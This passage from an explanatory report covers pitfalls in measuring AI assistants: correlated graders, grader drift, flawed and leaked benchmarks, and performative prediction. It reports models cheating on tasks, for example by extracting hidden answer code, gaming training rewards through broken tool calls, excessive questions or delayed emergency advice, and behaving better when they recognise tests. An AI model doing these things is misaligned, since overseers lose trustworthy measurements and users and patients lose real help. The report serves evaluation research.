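With a correlation of 0.2, ten graders are worth about 3.6, and no number of graders is worth more than five.

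*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, instruction style nor random seed explained their shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine graders from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Asking one grader repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

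Agreement among the AI graders on a panel is also poor evidence that people would agree with them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 AI graders on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the graders agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

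A provider can measure the correlation by comparing the panel's grades with human grades. Without human grades, it can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or its members are all making the same mistake.

### A changed grader or a changed assistant

An AI grader is a model too, often one that another company updates. If the assistant's error rate appears to rise from 4% to 5%, the assistant may have become worse, or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026, preprint) separates these two causes using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people grade before monitoring starts. The current grader rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and an anytime-valid test tracks the difference between its scores and the human grades. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the grader can shift that difference.

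A second test monitors the scores of live answers. Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the live alarm, and to the assistant otherwise.

Li tried this with 200 anchors, scoring one after every five live answers. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original grader, the anchor scores revealed the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 to 550 answers. The rule never flagged the system under test, but partly because the new grader was more lenient and the live test detects only falling scores.

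A stricter grader was a harder test for the rule because it made the system look worse. With a window of 300 answers, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. But the anchor test has to be fast enough. In a simulation with only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. The common practice of repeating an ordinary test on a rolling window raised false alarms on the same kind of data in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

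For a performance bound, a more lenient grader is the greater danger, because it hides errors without setting off an alarm on live scores. Anchors can catch it, but they have blind spots of their own:

- If a new statute makes the human grades out of date, a grader that knows the new law appears to have become worse.
- A grader that changes only on one subject may not move the average.
- If the assistant and the grader change together, the rule reports only the grader.
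- The anchors are answers from earlier versions, so they may not include the kinds of mistake that the latest version makes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases.

The provider can prevent some changes in grading by fixing the grader's model, instructions and settings. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the provider has to replace the grader, it can't assume that a newer one is better. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax models. The latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing.

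### Flawed tests and leaked answers

For programming questions, the provider can run the code instead of asking a grader, but the tests may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model gets credit for a problem if its code change passes tests it can't see. Three engineers vetted each problem when OpenAI created the benchmark.

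The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

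These figures don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a model. It found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

Models had prior knowledge of the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included an unstated requirement that apparently came from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for knowledge of the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, and Epoch AI, a separate research organisation, labels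 it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so a believable score can contain both errors. OpenAI's audit also left out the problems that o3 solved, where most tests that accept wrong solutions would be found. Those are the tests that would let a bad model meet a performance bound.

Test questions can leak into the training data, which is a separate problem from a test becoming less reliable through repeated use. When an assistant is continually fine-tuned on user conversations, a leak can happen whenever a user pastes in a public test question and its answer. If a tenth of the test has leaked and the assistant gets all of those questions right, a true error rate of 5.5% will be measured as 4.95%.

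The provider can search its training data for test questions, but a simple search misses translations and paraphrases. It can also try to get the model to recite the questions, as OpenAI did, but a model that fails to recite a question may still have learned from it. The best check is to write new questions and keep them private. A lower score on the new questions suggests that the old ones leaked into the training data, unless the new ones are harder.

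### Scoring rules that decide the result

Even with sound tests, evaluators must decide what to do with odd cases, such as a model that cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, faced this decision when measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

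METR (2026) gives three results from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change METR's conclusions.

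The rule for scoring cheating can also decide whether a model meets a performance bound. Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 programming tasks. It solves 930 properly, fails 20 and cheats on 50. Its failure rate is 7.0% if cheating counts as failure, 2.1% if the provider leaves those tasks out, and 2.0% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure exceeds a 5% limit. Leaving tasks out probably makes the failure rate look too low, because models are likely to cheat most on tasks that they can't solve otherwise. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks by leaving out attempts that involved cheating.

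A provider should therefore choose the rule before the test and also report the result under the other two. This makes the choice visible, but undetected cheating still counts as success under all three rules.

### Training that pursues the score

Training on a score encourages whatever raises it, including behaviour that the developer didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from Cursor's release loop. In one, the model, Composer, had to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Discarding awkward cases distorts a test result, but in training it also encouraged the model to produce more of them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

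The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor doesn't say in its post how common either behaviour became.

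A similar change could improve a figure in a contract. Suppose users keep 90% of the model's edits on 900 easy requests and 50% on 100 hard ones, or 86% overall. If the model answers every hard request with a question instead of an edit, the figure rises to 90%, although users get less help.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is more likely to be caught in production than in simulated training, because real users complain. This is reasonable for failures that users notice, but a patient who never receives a warning can't complain that it is missing. In a clinical study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, the reward added up points for separate items, which let a model delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. The model did worse after training than before on physicians' criteria that had not been used in training.

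A team can cause the same problem without training, by trying many instructions and keeping the ones that score best. One instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one grader but by only 13.1 according to another. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

To catch gaming, a provider can track quantities outside the reward, such as how often the model edits, asks or refuses. This works only if the gaming changes one of these quantities. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend comparing the new version with the old on audit data. The people judging the comparison should not know which version wrote each answer or how the AI grader scored it. They can still miss faults that the grader missed, especially omissions.

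### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of ordinary conversations but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the test will measure a rate of 0.5%.

To tell whether a model recognises tests, researchers usually look for remarks in its written reasoning that a request looks like a test. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, such remarks became much more common during reinforcement learning. The overview *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also cites a study that followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its training. The remarks were almost absent after general training and much more common after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation made them rarer, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made them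 more common again. A provider that mixes these methods could therefore see test recognition rise and fall between versions.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. One study in the overview found that adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models, while another found that the remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, the remarks reduced covert rule-breaking. Recognition probably affects refusals more than it affects medical knowledge, since knowing that a question is a test doesn't supply the answer.

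The absence of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that a model does not recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a preprint from November, describes a model whose training suppressed such remarks. The model could still infer from a prompt that it was being tested almost as well as the original model could. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but considers it likely that the models sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work has also made models score better on safety tests without any such remarks. A provider that trains on a broad mix of text may include such documents by accident.

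Drawing the test from real conversations removes many of the clues that a model could use to recognise it as a test. The provider can then compare the test result with grades from live traffic. A difference may mean that the model recognised the test or that the inputs have shifted. For rare dangerous behaviour, the live sample will usually be too small to show any difference.

### Predictions that change the outcome

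Sometimes acting on a model's answer changes whether the answer turns out to be right. Researchers call this performative prediction. The risk then depends on the model in two ways:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(f)}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $D(f)$ is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when model $f$ is in service. A new model changes its own predictions and also the outcomes it will face.

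Suppose hospitals use the assistant to warn nurses about patients who are likely to deteriorate overnight. It warns them about 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without help. The nurses treat all 100 and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations. In the records, 20 warnings now count as correct and 80 as false alarms, so the assistant's score falls as the nurses prevent more deteriorations.

Suppose the provider retrains the assistant on these records. The candidate learns that such patients have only a 20% chance of deteriorating, so it predicts that none of the 100 will deteriorate.

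| Version | Errors in the existing records | Errors once in service |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, which warns | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Candidate, which doesn't warn | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The candidate easily beats the incumbent on the release test. Once it replaces the incumbent, nobody treats the next 100 such patients, and 80 deteriorate. That is 60 more than under the incumbent, although the two versions have the same error rate in service. Retraining on these patients' records would bring the warnings back, and the cycle could repeat.

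A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If the assistant predicts that a patient won't benefit from intensive care, doctors may withhold it. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct in the records. This problem is harder to notice because the score improves.

For predictions with low stakes, the provider can hold back a random share of the warnings and compare what happens with and without them. No hospital should do this with patients who may die. A hospital can record whether staff acted on each warning, but the warnings they ignored are a poor comparison, because staff tend to ignore the ones they find implausible. Physicians who don't know the outcome can judge whether what the nurses knew that evening justified each warning. Their judgement can't show what would have happened without treatment, and if a warning rests on a mistaken belief that the physicians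 share, they will approve it.
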